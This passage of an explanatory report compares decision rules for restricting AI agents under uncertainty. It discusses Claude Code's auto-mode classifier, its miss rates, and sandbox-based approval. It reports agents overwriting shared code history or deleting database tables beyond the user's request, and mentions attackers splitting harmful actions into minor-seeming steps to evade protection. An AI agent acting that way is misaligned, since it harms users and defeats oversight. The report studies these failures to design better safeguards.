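In the example, this equals the expected return with ε = 1 − α, but α expresses the designers' optimism instead of a probability. With more than two models, the rule can give bad answers because it uses only the highest and lowest returns. A policy that returns 100 under nine models and 0 under one gets the same score as a policy that returns 100 under one and 0 under nine.

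*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces this flaw to conditions that seem harmless. One is that only the returns matter, not which model produces which return. Another is that merging two models makes no difference if each option has the same return under both. If one policy returns 0, 0 and 100 under three models and another returns 100, 100 and 0, merging the first two models leaves each policy with one return of 0 and one of 100, so the two are equally good. The second policy is also as good as one that returns 0, 100 and 100, because only the order differs. The first policy must therefore be as good as this third one, even though the third is never worse and is better under the second model.

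But the merging condition prevents designers from changing the decision by listing one kind of failure as ten nearly identical models, which would distort a simple average over models. Gaspars-Wieloch also finds that Hurwicz's rule can give illogical results, and proposes combining it with such averages. The combined procedures need one more parameter, which sets the width of the ranges of relatively good and bad results.

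The rule with a floor comes from Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*. They find the best achievable worst case, keep only the options whose worst case is within a chosen amount of it, and pick the one with the best average result under a guessed probability distribution. The best worst-case return in the example is 70, so a permitted shortfall of 10 allows B but a shortfall of 9 does not. Reducing the permitted shortfall from 10 to 9 therefore lowers the nominal return from 94 to 70. Randomising makes the drop smaller, since a mixture of 90% B and 10% C has a worst-case return of 61, which meets the limit of 9, and a nominal return of 91.6.

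Measuring the floor from the best achievable worst case guarantees that some policy meets it. Qi, Dhillon and Vladimirsky (2021) point out in *Optimality and Robustness in Path-Planning Under Initial Uncertainty* that a floor set in absolute terms might have no solution. They study a vehicle that must set off before learning which of several targets it has to reach. They also test a limit on the *probability* of a late arrival. In one example with a limit of 25%, the best plan picks one of two waypoints at random, with probabilities of 39% and 61%. Such a limit avoids ruling out a good plan because of one very unlikely target, but it treats all violations alike. If the off-nominal return only has to stay above zero in 99% of runs, a policy can meet the limit whether A loses 400 or 4 million in the remaining 1%.

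Minimax regret compares each policy with the best policy for the same model, whereas baseline regret compares it with a fixed baseline policy. The best returns in the example are 100 under the nominal model and 70 under the other, so the largest regret is 470 for A, 10 for B and 30 for C. The rule selects B because its largest regret is the smallest. In *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, Manski lists two advantages of the rule, which are that it needs no probabilities and that it gives balanced consideration to all possible conditions.

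The main defect of minimax regret, which Chernoff pointed out in 1954, is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose a policy D is added that returns 20 under the nominal model and 95 under the other. B's largest regret rises to 35, while C's stays at 30 and D's is 80, so the designers now choose C. If a safety mechanism then removes D, they go back to B. Banning a policy they were not going to use has raised their nominal return from 70 to 94 and lowered their worst-case return from 70 to 60. This doesn't violate the subset inequality, since the designers are not maximising either of these returns, but it makes the measured effects of a restriction very hard to interpret.

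A safety constraint differs from the other three rules because no amount of return can make up for breaking it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for such constraints where a harm is irreversible and could exceed what an institution is willing to bear. Detecting the harm afterwards is then not enough, so the agent must either lack permission for the action or need authorisation from a separate system. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has such rules. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the automatic check on the agent's commands should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party. A user who wants to send them must leave the automatic mode or run the command personally.

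With a constraint, designers don't have to put a value on a catastrophe, but nothing limits how much return they give up to avoid it. If no return may fall below 65, they must choose C over B, and they would still have to if C's nominal return were 66 and B's were 10,000. To check whether they accept this, they can calculate how bad B's off-nominal outcome would have to be to justify choosing C, much as a Lagrange multiplier shows how much return they would gain by slightly loosening a safety budget. With ε = 1%, C has a higher expected value than B only if B's off-nominal outcome is really worth less than about −2,300, rather than the 60 in the table. That could be true if the recorded return leaves out injuries or legal liability. If the designers don't believe the outcome is that bad, the constraint is too strict.

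### The dispute over worst-case reasoning

Critics of worst-case reasoning object that its results depend on the uncertainty set, which designers choose and which can be arbitrary. Varying A's off-nominal return shows how much this matters:

| A's off-nominal return | Benefit of replacing A with B | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 37.5% |
| 0 | 60 | 9.1% |
| −400 | 460 | 1.3% |
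| −4,000 | 4,060 | 0.15% |
| −40,000 | 40,060 | 0.015% |

Designers can make the benefit as large as they like by imagining a sufficiently terrible scenario. Yet C has the highest worst-case return in every row, so maximising J_W selects C whether A's loss is mild or ruinous. That choice is also fragile, because adding a third model under which C returns 55 and B still returns at least 60 would change it to B and raise the nominal return by 24.

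The statistician Leonard Savage raised a different objection in 1951, which Manski quotes. Savage called the rule "ultra-pessimistic" because it can lead people to ignore any amount of evidence. Manski gives the example of choosing between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one with an unknown rate. If the new treatment is inferior, any plan that sometimes adopts it does worse than keeping the old one. The plan with the best worst case is therefore to keep the old treatment, however well the new one does in trials. Minimax regret instead leads roughly to adopting whichever treatment had the higher success rate. By the same reasoning, designers who only maximise worst-case return might never relax a restriction, however many safe runs they observe.

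Defenders reply that the probabilities are often unknown. Abraham Wald, who developed the worst-case approach in statistics, considered it reasonable in that situation. The table supports this defence when the possible loss is large. If A could lose 40,000, designers would need about 20,000 clean runs to show that ε is below the break-even point. They could instead switch to B, which lowers the nominal return by only 6. But if A returns 0 under off-nominal conditions, about 32 clean runs are enough, and it would be a mistake to ignore evidence that is so easy to collect.

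Uncertainty about ε does not by itself justify choosing C over B. Expected return is linear in ε, so only the average of the designers' estimates matters. If they think ε is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%, the average is 2.55%, which is high enough to justify banning A but far below the 70.6% needed to justify banning B as well. To justify C this way, they would have to believe that off-nominal conditions are more common than nominal ones.

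Defenders have a stronger case when an adversary chooses the conditions. If an attacker can strike in every run, ε equals 1 and C is the best policy. But many attackers have limited resources and go where they can do the most damage, so ε depends on the policy. Suppose attackers strike 5% of runs under A, where each attack lowers the return by 500, but only 0.1% under B, where each lowers it by 34. The expected returns are 75 for A and about 94 for B. An evaluator who assumed 0.1% for both policies would get 99.5 for A and wrongly keep it. Worst-case reasoning is therefore a good reason to remove A, whose losses would attract attackers, but it is a reason to give up B only if attacks will be nearly constant.

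### Protecting only high-stakes actions

Designers can also reduce the performance loss by applying the strictest protection to only some actions. If a defence lowers performance by 30% on the actions it covers, and it covers 1% of equally weighted actions, the overall loss is 0.3%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a similar approach to human oversight. People cannot approve every action in an agent's long chains of steps, so the amount of oversight should depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would let an agent read low-risk data with only narrow permissions and a log, but would require the owner's approval for payments, deletions, deployments and messages to outsiders.

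Some evidence suggests that few agent actions are dangerous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A language model labeled each call in isolation, so it could have missed harm that builds up over several innocent-looking calls. Irreversibility is also an imperfect measure of danger, because an email to a customer can't be undone but is usually harmless, while a hospital's computer outage can be reversed but may still cause harm.

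The 0.3% figure depends on the equal weights. If the protected 1% of actions account for 20% of the value of the agent's work, a 30% loss on them is a 6% loss overall. A single failure can also ruin a whole task. If every failure does so, and a task takes 40 actions, each with a 1% chance of needing protection, then a 30% failure rate among protected actions makes the agent lose about 11% of its tasks. Extra computation can be significant too. One defence described earlier used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, so using it for 1% of the work would still raise total token use by about 29%.

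A more serious weakness is that someone or something has to recognise the high-stakes actions in advance. Claude Code's auto mode is a large practical test of this. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit the current project freely, but riskier commands go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them. A fast first check blocks anything doubtful, and a slower one reconsiders what the first blocked. Together, the two checks wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

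In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested the system on 253 actions in deliberately ambiguous situations, where the user's aim was clear but how far the agent could go was not, and found a miss rate of 81%. This stress test does not estimate the miss rate in ordinary use, but selective protection depends on good recognition in ambiguous cases like these.

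The break-even formula shows how much such misses matter. Suppose selective protection lowers the price of avoiding A's losses from 6 to 0.6 but loses the share of the 460 benefit that comes from protecting the actions it misses. Extending protection to every action would then add 5.4 to the price. With a miss rate of 17%, the extension would regain a benefit of about 78 and be worthwhile if ε is above 6.5%. With a miss rate of 81%, it would regain about 373 and be worthwhile if ε is above 1.4%, which is almost the same threshold as without selective protection.

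Selective protection should be compared with the review people actually do, which is not always careful. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, but the decline suggests that asking for fewer approvals could make each one more effective. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes the right number of requests as an open research question. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

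Some harmful actions look exactly like what the user asked for. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two that auto mode allowed. In one, a user told the agent to run a deployment tool, which also overwrote a source file. In the other, a database update also deleted three tables. The paper's system, CAPER, runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and then judges the resulting changes. It blocked both commands, and the agent then finished both tasks safely. The sandbox added about 0.5 seconds to each allowed command. This works well for files and databases, but a sandbox cannot show how a stranger will use a leaked password. Attackers can also split a harmful action into steps that each seem too minor to need protection.

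### What to report

An evaluation of a restriction should state:

- the unrestricted baseline, and whether it had the same training, computing time and number of attempts as the restricted agent
- the class of policies that the restriction allows, and how the architecture enforces it
- the price under a stated nominal model, with its margin of error
- each off-nominal measure separately, such as worst-case return, tail cost or a score hidden from the agent
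- the uncertainty set or list of attacks, the reasons for choosing it, and how the results change when it grows or shrinks
- the number of tasks, runs and searches for failures, for both agents
- the break-even probability of each restriction given the others, with a definition of off-nominal conditions that does not depend on the agent's behaviour
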